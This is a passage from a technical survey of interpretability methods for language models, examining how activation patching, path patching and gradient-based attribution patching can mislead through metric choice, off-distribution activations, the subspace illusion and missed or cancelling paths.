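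The metric can even change which tokens seem to matter more. In the factual recall experiment with noise, Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token with the total for the middle subject tokens. The last token's total was 1.74 times as large by probability but only 0.77 times as large by logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger effect under the second metric. With token replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22, so the last token had the larger effect under both.

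Logit difference can't detect a head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. Zhang and Nanda consider this an advantage, since such a head doesn't help choose between the names. But a researcher who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all needs a different metric, such as the total probability of all names.

Logit difference can also make damage to the model look like recovery. Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, where the model favours "John". A patch that damages the model so that it no longer prefers either name moves the difference to 0, so the restored share is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The patch appears to recover half the behaviour, although it supplies no information about "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately, because a real contribution should raise "Mary" and not just lower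 "John".

### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored a window of adjacent MLP layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects over the same window. With the original settings, which used noise to corrupt the prompt and probability as the metric, restoring the layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects for windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

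Part of this gap could come from the metric. Suppose the logit difference starts at −5 and restoring each of five layers raises it by 1. In the two-answer example, restoring any one layer raises the probability of the right answer by about 0.011, so the five separate effects add up to 0.056. Restoring all five together raises it by 0.49, almost nine times as much, even though the layers don't interact. However, joint patching typically gave peaks at least 20% higher across metrics, including logit difference, so the use of probability can't explain the whole gap.

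Zhang and Nanda suggest two other explanations. Restoring a whole window of layers keeps corrupted information from passing through them, whereas restoring a single layer leaves its neighbours corrupted. The layers may also compute something together that none of them can compute alone.

Adding up the effects of patching single layers misses a contribution that depends on several layers at once. Patching a window of adjacent layers together can detect it, but a high score for layers 14 to 18 doesn't show which of those five layers matter. Zhang and Nanda advise starting with single layers and using windows only when the single-layer effects are small.

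### Varying the tokens within one task

The same choices also matter when a search algorithm decides what to patch. In a June 2026 study of copying, Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. Each prompt contained a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and the model had to predict D.

They sampled tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control group sampled by natural frequency. All tokens were lowercase words, and every band had the same mix of lengths. For each of five Pythia models, they extracted three circuits per group, each from a fresh set of tokens.

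In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, while two from different bands shared 36.6%. In the 70-million-parameter model, the figures were 79.5% and 76.3%. Changing the band made a small but statistically reliable difference in all five models, but rerunning the search on new tokens from the same band made a much larger difference.

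The main evidence for a single mechanism is that connections found for one group of prompts also help on the others. The team started with the connections common to all five groups and added those found for only one group. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that group's own prompts and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other groups was 81–97% of the gain on the group's own prompts. Connections that handled only rare tokens, for example, should have helped much less with common ones. In small transformers that the team had trained to follow two different rules, connections for one rule didn't help with the other at all.

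The successful swaps of activations between bands are less convincing evidence. They replaced the residual stream at the last token, and in two of the four larger models they worked best in the last layer. The model has nearly finished computing the answer by then, so the result shows that the bands store the answer in the same format, but not that they compute it in the same way.

Whole circuits also transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on common tokens, while circuits from the two more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on rare tokens. The team attributes this to size, since the rare-token circuits had more connections. A replication on subject-verb agreement supports this explanation. Its circuits for rarer words weren't systematically larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for more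 common words transferred better.

The study also shows that a coarse evaluation can make a circuit seem almost complete when it lacks most of the necessary connections. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Evaluating the connections common to all groups this way raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only the selected connections.

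The corrupted prompts limit what the study can show about token frequency. The team corrupted each prompt by replacing the repeated A B C with random tokens from the same frequency band. If the model handles rare tokens differently in some general way, it does so on both prompts, and the comparison cancels out that difference.

There is some evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently. In layer-by-layer readouts of the models' predictions, the prediction for rare tokens settled 78–90% of the way through the model, compared with 61–72% for common ones. The cause is unknown. The transfer results are good evidence that the models copy rare and common tokens in the same way, but not that they process them identically.

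### What one template can establish

Changing the whole sentence can matter more than changing individual words in it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate IOI circuit for each prompt. Their method needs no corrupted prompt, because it uses the weights and activations to identify which earlier signals make each head attend where it does. They used 15 wordings, each with the indirect object mentioned either before or after the subject.

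In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups by name order, regardless of wording. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they grouped by wording instead. A researcher who tested several wordings but only one name order would miss the main variation in GPT-2 small.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both GPT-2 groups, but the signals that direct its attention differ markedly. When the indirect object comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When the indirect object comes first, that signal is no use, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues call these generated labels suggestive. Still, a score for the whole head can be high in both cases without showing that different signals control its attention.

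In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between variants of a task that differ in syntax, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did.

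Only three of the 21 IOI pairs transferred both ways, but all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence did. Makou and colleagues used essentially the latter task, so the two studies agree where they overlap. We can't assume that the finding of a single mechanism for copying holds for IOI.

Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in the test prompts, but not for the possibility that repeating the search would find a different circuit. Variation between searches could explain some of the borderline failures, but it is less likely to explain the largest ones. For example, in a task that asks which object is in which box, one circuit recovered 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour when the question concerned the first object, but 27% when it concerned the eighth.

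Pooling different templates doesn't solve the problem, because one circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for a circuit on an equal mixture of addition and the box task in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's behaviour on addition and 70% on the box task. Yet the circuit found for addition alone scored −17% on the box task, and the circuit found for the box task alone scored 12% on addition. The mixture circuit's high score did not reveal that it contained two mechanisms.

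A patching result from one template therefore supports a claim only about that template, corruption and metric. For instance, it can show that certain heads carry the identity of the repeated name in sentences where the indirect object comes first. To claim that the same heads perform IOI in general, a researcher would have to test the other name order and other wordings, and report each result separately.

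## Patched activations the model would not produce by itself

Patching can put a model into an internal state that no prompt produces. This is easy to see when the inserted values are artificial, as with Gaussian noise, or when zeroing a head changes the normalisation scale for everything else. It can also happen when the inserted activation comes from an ordinary run, because the patch combines it with the context of another prompt. For example, denoising name mover 9.9 in an ABC run adds support for "Mary" to a sentence that never mentions Mary.

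Mixing activations from two prompts can change the answer more than switching the whole prompt does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied the residual stream at the adjective and verb of one film review into a review of the opposite sentiment. In two neighbouring layers of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, this moved the answer 120–122% as far as replacing the whole review did. Only one of the seven models they tested behaved this way.

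### How patching creates new combinations

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping coordinates between activations usually produces one outside the ordinary range eventually. For example, if ordinary activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both ordinary. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Swaps stay within the ordinary range for every pair only if every combination of ordinary coordinate values is itself ordinary. The same reasoning applies to whole components, so if two heads always write matching outputs, patching only one of them creates a mismatch.

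Researchers often want such a mismatch, because separating things that normally occur together lets them distinguish their effects. The mismatch becomes a problem when they treat the model's response to the new combination as evidence of how it handles ordinary prompts.

To see how common these departures are, Grant and colleagues compared ordinary and altered activations in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested three interventions: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping a learned part of an activation. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, which is how far the points in one set of activations must move, on average, to match another set. All three interventions produced larger distances than a baseline that compared ordinary activations with each other.

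The study doesn't measure how often these departures lead to wrong conclusions, and none of the three interventions is ordinary patching of a whole head or layer. Its experiments don't show that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, although Nadaf cites it for that claim.

### False positives and missed changes

A patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. One of Grant and colleagues' examples is a network that answers "yes" if

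y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

is positive. On ordinary inputs h₁ always equals h₂, so the two cancel and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, or "yes", and the state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1, or "no". Copying only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1. The answer flips to "no", so h₂ seems to carry the decision, although it has no net influence on ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but the erasure of L0H2's output in GELU-4L is an approximate case.

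In another example, the patch activates a unit that is otherwise inactive. The network has three hidden units whose outputs can't go below 0, and it answers A if those outputs add up to more than 0. It has two ordinary states for answer A and two for answer B. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
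| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states now give A, as intended, but one does so through unit 3, which is inactive in all four ordinary states.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched states to the nearest mixture of ordinary A states. The network then stops classifying them as A, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the departure from ordinary states caused the effect. This isn't quite convincing, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states. No input produces that average either, and the network doesn't classify it as A.

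A patch can also change behaviour that the experiment doesn't test. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context value that favours it. Without the patch, the network in the first B state answers C only if the context value is above 1.25. With the patch, unit 3 adds to the support for C, so a value above 0.75 is enough. If all test prompts have context values below 0.75, the patch seems only to turn B into A. At a value of 1, it turns B into C. Testing more contexts can reveal such changes, but nobody can test every context.

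Other departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies an activation by a matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 leaves the result unchanged, however large v is. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never occurs alongside the other values in that state. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that does not affect the final answer may still alter what an intermediate layer computes, and would then mislead a researcher studying that layer.

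### The subspace illusion

A single activation can carry several kinds of information, so researchers also patch directions within it. For a direction v of length 1, a source activation s and a target activation t,

t_patched = t + (v · s − v · t) v

which leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this kind of patch can appear to find a feature by combining two unrelated directions. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, p and q. The number p is 1 if "Mary" comes first in the sentence and −1 if "John" does, but no later component uses it. Later components add 3q to the logit difference, though q is 0 on every ordinary prompt. Suppose we now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0).

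| Patched | Resulting state | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| p only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| q only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 3 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The two activations have projections of 1/√2 and −1/√2 on the diagonal, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The difference in p determines the size of the patch, but the patch changes q as well as p because it lies along the diagonal. A researcher who tested only the diagonal might conclude that the model uses it to represent name order.

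MLP layers can contain many directions like p. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the effect in layer 8's MLP at END. This MLP sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. The patches came from prompts with the two names in the opposite order and were meant to make the model predict the wrong name. In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

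| Patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8's MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared after removing the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output.

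The direction in the residual stream kept much more of its effect. Patching it still lowered the logit difference by 127.5% after the team removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, and the team considers the direction genuine. They recommend searching in the residual stream, because every signal passed on at that position has to go through it. They also recommend checking a direction's role by other means.

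They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. This is good evidence that a patch can succeed without isolating anything the layer has learned.

### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reproduced the original paper's main measurements but rejected the word "illusion". They argue that the test for illusory directions also rejects genuine ones. Their example is a small network from the original paper that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries x to the output, so patching it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But the part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives only 1.8. The supposedly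 genuine direction fails the test because it loses 80% of its effect.

That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and patching along it then gives the full 5. Wu and colleagues mistakenly say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger. The test still doesn't work in this network, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same rescaled part and so passes too.

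Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, which is a substantial effect for one direction in a layer that seemed to play no part.

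The reply's objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues had trained directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a fact, for example from "Paris" to "Rome", using a single pair of facts for each direction. Such a direction may simply force one particular answer. In the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the effect seems strongest when the method overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

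The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the model. In the example with p and q, patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the logit difference by 3, and patching along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −3. One could say that the activation contains two signals about name order that cancel out, and that the patch separates them. Makelov and colleagues recognise this possibility but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure. Patching the whole activation can't distinguish between these descriptions, because the effect would be 0 under both.

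### Learned directions with larger effects than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. If the change is small enough for the model to respond roughly linearly, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

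Suppose the two prompts' activations differ by (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis changes it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.207. The larger effect doesn't mean that the tilted direction represents the feature better. The subspace illusion would arise if the output depended only on the second coordinate, because patching the whole activation would then have no effect, while patching along the direction with the largest effect would change the output by 0.5.

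DAS normally trains with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for the desired answer, so it favours directions with such excess effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the final residual stream at the last token, where patching the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than replacing the prompt in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of replacing the prompt. When they changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the prompt, the learned effect was typically within about 3% of that target.

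They then tested sites throughout six smaller models. Patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the answer even though patching the whole activation, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

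Much of the excess came from changes in attention weights. When the team froze all later attention weights at their values in the unpatched run, 58% of the total excess disappeared, while patching whole activations kept 90% of its effect. A head's attention to a position depends on the activation there, but it may not depend on the part that differs between the two prompts. Patching the whole activation then leaves the head's attention almost unchanged. A learned direction can turn some of that difference into a change that does affect the head's attention, just as the diagonal turned a difference in p into a change in q.

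For example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Patching the whole activation at "cherished" in layer 10 had about 10% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while patching only the learned direction had 86%. When attention was frozen, the effect of patching the learned direction fell to 9%.

These results are strong evidence that the size of a learned effect depends on the training objective. But a direction isn't necessarily an illusion because patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole activation. This was also true of the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine (140.7% versus 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz go slightly too far in treating the effect of patching the whole activation as what the network itself produces. Patching a whole activation also mixes two prompts, as the Pythia result of over 120%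 shows, and it can miss a site that matters only in combination with several others.

### Distance as a warning sign

Measuring how far a patched activation is from ordinary ones can catch crude problems. For example, Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, which seems likely to move activations far from ordinary ones. Distance is much less useful for detecting the subspace illusion. In the example with p and q, the patched state (0, 1) has the same length as the ordinary states (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and it is closer to each of them (1.41) than they are to each other (2). Tanyel and Ayvaz note that patching along a learned direction never moves an activation further than patching the whole activation, so the size of the change needn't look unusual.

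Patched activations can be far from the model's ordinary activations without affecting the output. The effect depends on whether later components respond to the unusual part, which a single distance doesn't measure.

Nadaf's software library classifies patches by both distance and effect size. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction, and flags patches with a distance above 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses, and harmless otherwise. This rule would label many genuine causes harmful, since they also have large effects. It would also label a patch harmless if its effect appears only in contexts the researcher didn't test.

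The threshold of 2 is also questionable. If ordinary activations are normally distributed in k dimensions, their typical Mahalanobis distance is about √k, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions. Unless the library rescales the distance, a threshold of 2 would flag almost every ordinary activation with that many dimensions.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how the model Gemma 3 generates statements of confidence in its answers. Interventions at two neighbouring tokens moved the activations about equally far from their original values, but had very different effects on the stated confidence. This is good evidence that general disruption doesn't explain the effects, since it should have affected both positions similarly. It doesn't rule out a pathway the model doesn't normally use that starts at only one of them.

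Grant and colleagues propose reducing the distance during training. For each patch, they average ordinary activations that have the feature values intended for the patched one, then add a penalty to DAS training when the patched activation differs from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 and accuracy of about 99.9%, compared with 0.032 and about 99.7% for ordinary DAS.

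The penalty also improved results when Grant and colleagues learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the new classes. But these runs used only three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may partly explain the relation. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty doesn't specifically target harmful departures and can't guarantee that no hidden pathway remains. The penalty also can't help with ordinary activation patching, which has no direction to train.

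A better check tests what the unusual part of an activation does. Grant and colleagues describe a procedure that estimates the local range of ordinary activations, isolates the part of the patched activation that falls outside it, and adds that part to many other activations. If the outputs change, the unusual part isn't harmless. In the example with p and q, this would show that the unusual value of q changes the logit difference by 3. The procedure depends on a good estimate of the ordinary range, and it can still miss effects in contexts outside the test set.

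To judge such checks, researchers need cases where they already know which patches are misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates these cases by adding pathways to real models. The added pathways have no effect when the model runs normally on the benchmark's prompts, but certain interventions activate them. The paper then scores detection methods on whether they recognise those interventions.

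## Paths left out by path patching and its gradient approximations

Path patching changes only what travels along chosen connections, so it can separate some mechanisms that look the same when researchers patch whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such mechanisms. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, and B reads from A and boosts or partly cancels A's contribution. Patching either A or B changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only with amplification or calibration.

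The sizes of the ordinary patching effects sometimes give the difference away. If A acts only through B, and nothing else that B reads differs between the prompts, noising A and noising B have the same effect. But a third component, Z, is enough to hide this. Let a and z be the signals from A and Z, both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and compare two networks:

mediation: A writes nothing towards the answer, B writes 3a − 2z, Z writes 2z

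amplification: A writes 2a, B writes a, Z writes nothing

The logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt in both.

| Patched in the clean run | Mediation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 |
| Only the direct route from A to the output | 0 | 2 |
| Only the route from A through B | 3 | 1 |

Denoising the three components gives the same scores as noising them, so single-component patching cannot distinguish the two networks, but one path patching experiment can. The IOI circuit contains both structures, with mediation through the S-inhibition heads and calibration by the negative name movers.

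### What a search over paths misses

Path patching freezes the attention heads outside the chosen route, so backup heads can't respond to the patch. But Wang and colleagues don't freeze the MLP layers, so a head's "direct" effect on the logits includes routes through later MLPs. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has three MLP layers after it, in layers 9, 10 and 11. Its output can pass through or skip each of them, which gives 2³ = 8 routes. Suppose the head writes nothing towards either name, but a later MLP layer reads its output and writes +2 towards "Mary". The head's direct effect is then 2, the same as if it had written the +2 itself.

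Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the IOI task well after they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but couldn't do it at all after they removed all eleven of those layers together. Removing eleven layers would probably damage most behaviours, so this doesn't show that the layers do anything specific to IOI, but it does mean that some of what the path scores attribute to heads may depend on them.

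A search that works backwards from the output can also miss paths, because it never tests the inputs to a component it has already ruled out. In the toy network, B has no effect at the first step, so the search never tests the connection from N that keeps B inactive.

Path patching can also skip some inputs of the components it keeps. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues traced only the queries. They left out the values because these heads seem to copy whatever token they read, and the keys because the indirect object comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little information about the task. The guess about the keys was reasonable but may be wrong. If the signal that Franco and colleagues found marking the indirect object is stored at the name's own position, it would reach name mover 9.9 through the head's keys.

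Routes that matter only jointly are harder to find. If two routes carry the same signal and either is enough, patching one at a time gives 0 for both, as in the OR circuit. Testing pairs of routes would reveal this, but there are far too many pairs. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers (12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers), and a signal can pass through or skip each one, which gives 2²⁴ routes, or about 16.8 million, and about 141 trillion pairs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes paths in the same way, as sets of layers. At 100 tests a second, testing the single routes would take about two days for one pair of prompts. Counting the 12 heads of each attention layer separately raises the number of routes to about 95 quadrillion, even without distinguishing queries, keys and values.

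Finally, effects can cancel when researchers average them over prompts. Suppose a route always favours the name that comes first. It raises the logit difference by 1 when that name is the indirect object and lowers it by 1 when it is the subject, so its average effect over a balanced set of prompts is 0. Kramár and colleagues measure this with

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the effects| / (sum of their absolute values)

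which is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. With effects of +1 on 60 prompts and −1 on 40, it is 1 − 20/100 = 0.8. They found frequent cancellation across prompts, so they average absolute effects instead.

Researchers sometimes want effects to cancel. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the example of asking a model which of two animals is bigger. Adding the same questions with "smaller" cancels any general preference for the more common animal name, which leaves the parts that deal with size. But the average can't show whether a route does nothing or has strong effects in both directions.

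### Testing a whole set of paths

Researchers can avoid scoring millions of routes by testing a whole hypothesis about which ones matter, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did for induction heads. Their score starts from the

unexplained effect = average of δ(G(x), G_P(x, x′))

Here G(x) is the model's normal output, and G_P(x, x′) is its output when the supposedly important paths P keep the original input x and all others get the counterfactual input x′. The distance δ can be the absolute change in loss, for example. Comparing the unexplained effect with the effect of changing the whole input gives a score:

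proportion explained = 1 − (unexplained effect) / (average of δ(G(x), G(x′)))

A hypothesis that includes all paths scores 100% by definition, so a high score means little unless the hypothesis includes few paths. A bad hypothesis can score below 0%.

The test is most useful when a hypothesis fails. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' second explanation of induction heads scored 48.6%. Letting the heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised this to 55.2%. Looking at individual tokens, the team then found that the restricted model did worse on words that had already appeared, such as "Newport" in an article about the Newport festivals. They concluded that one of the two heads also makes earlier tokens more likely, regardless of what came before them. Adding the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%, which leaves more than a quarter unexplained.

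A set of paths that passes the test is sufficient but may be incomplete. In an example adapted from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, five identical components take a majority vote. A hypothesis that lists any three of them has an unexplained effect of 0, but it leaves out two components that also vote on every input.

The choice of scale can make a hypothesis look better than it is. Suppose the model is almost always right, and changing the whole input raises its loss by 10. A hypothesis whose loss is off by 0.5 then explains 95% of that increase. If the baseline were instead the loss of 0.69 from guessing evenly between two names, the same hypothesis would explain only 28%.

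Errors can also cancel out in some metrics. Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by its average logit difference, so a circuit whose logit difference was 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would get a perfect score. Averaging the absolute error across prompts avoids this, but a sample can still miss rare failures. If a hypothesis fails on one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

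The result also applies only to the inputs and counterfactuals in the test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it usually continues with a larger number. Keeping only the paths through eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the behaviour. But the counterfactual prompts also contained numbers, so a head that only detects whether a number is present could not affect the score. Head 5.6 may be such a head, since adding noise to its input lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, while giving it a different number left the probability at 88.0%.

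### Estimating patches from gradients

Even one run for each connection soon takes a lot of compute. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. Patching single neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla would require 2.7 billion runs for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár and colleagues.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper estimate. Despite its name, attribution patching approximates activation patching, not logit attribution. It treats the model as a straight line around its current state:

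estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is a component's activation, a′ is its replacement, and g is the gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes with each number in a. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation used to get gradients in training) give the estimates for every component. For a single connection, the formula multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. Nanda estimates that this makes patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster.

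The estimate fails when the gradient at the starting point differs greatly from the average gradient over the whole change. For example, a head might attend to either "Mary" or "John". When only one key changes, the softmax becomes a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the attention score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose the head adds 4σ(s) to the logit difference, and s is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one.

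attention to "Mary": σ(6) = 0.9975, σ(−2) = 0.1192

exact fall: 4 × (0.9975 − 0.1192) = 3.51

gradient at s = 6: 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0099

estimated fall: 8 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.08

The head's attention is saturated, meaning it is so close to 1 that a slight change in the score has almost no effect, although a large change removes most of the head's contribution. Attribution patching can't distinguish this head from one whose contribution really falls by only 0.08, while exact patching can. The estimate would be 3.36 if it started from the corrupted prompt, where attention is not saturated.

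In Nanda's IOI experiments, the estimates were good for attention heads but bad for whole residual streams and for the first MLP layer. Replacing a whole residual stream is a large change, and the gradient of layer normalisation approximates such changes poorly. Nanda therefore recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then patching the top candidates exactly. This second step exposes inflated estimates, but it leaves out components with estimates near 0, so false negatives are the more serious problem.

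### False negatives in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues found two common kinds of false negative in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The first is caused by saturated attention, as in the example. They correct for it by recalculating the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from that point on. In the example, this gives the exact answer of 3.51, because the head's contribution is proportional to its attention weight. On a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in, this change produced most of the improvement for attention components in the largest model.

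The second kind arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value. One fix is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, the estimate in that pass rises to 5, which makes the component noticeable.

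The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Of the three missed neurons that the second remedy helped most, two fit the explanation, with direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. The remedy helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues don't use the remedy for single connections, because scoring each connection separately can already reveal routes that cancel.

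To limit what the estimates could have missed, they also set aside the top-ranked components, patch random subsets of the rest and calculate an upper bound on the largest remaining effect. This assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is a poor check for redundant components. If each component has a 1% chance of being included in a subset, a particular pair appears together in only one subset in 10,000 on average.

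### Circuits from estimated connections

Hanna and colleagues tested whether estimated scores lead to good circuits. They scored every connection in GPT-2 small by exact patching, by edge attribution patching (the gradient estimate for single connections), and by a variant with integrated gradients. This variant averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and clean prompts, usually five, so that one saturated point can't determine the score. In the attention example, averaging the gradient at five evenly spaced scores gives 3.11, which is much closer to 3.51 than the original estimate of 0.08.

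They then built circuits of increasing size for six tasks and measured faithfulness, with 1 meaning that a circuit fully reproduces the model's performance.

- On IOI, circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8, while both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference.
- On greater-than, integrated gradients improved faithfulness by about 0.1 for small circuits. On naming a capital's country, the improvement was at least 0.2 at every size.
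- On subject-verb agreement, circuits from the plain estimate failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. The other methods did better because they gave a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP layer.

On subject-verb agreement, one missed connection left many selected components with no route from the prompt. Hanna and colleagues removed such components, which left nothing of the circuits that started with 100 and 200 connections.

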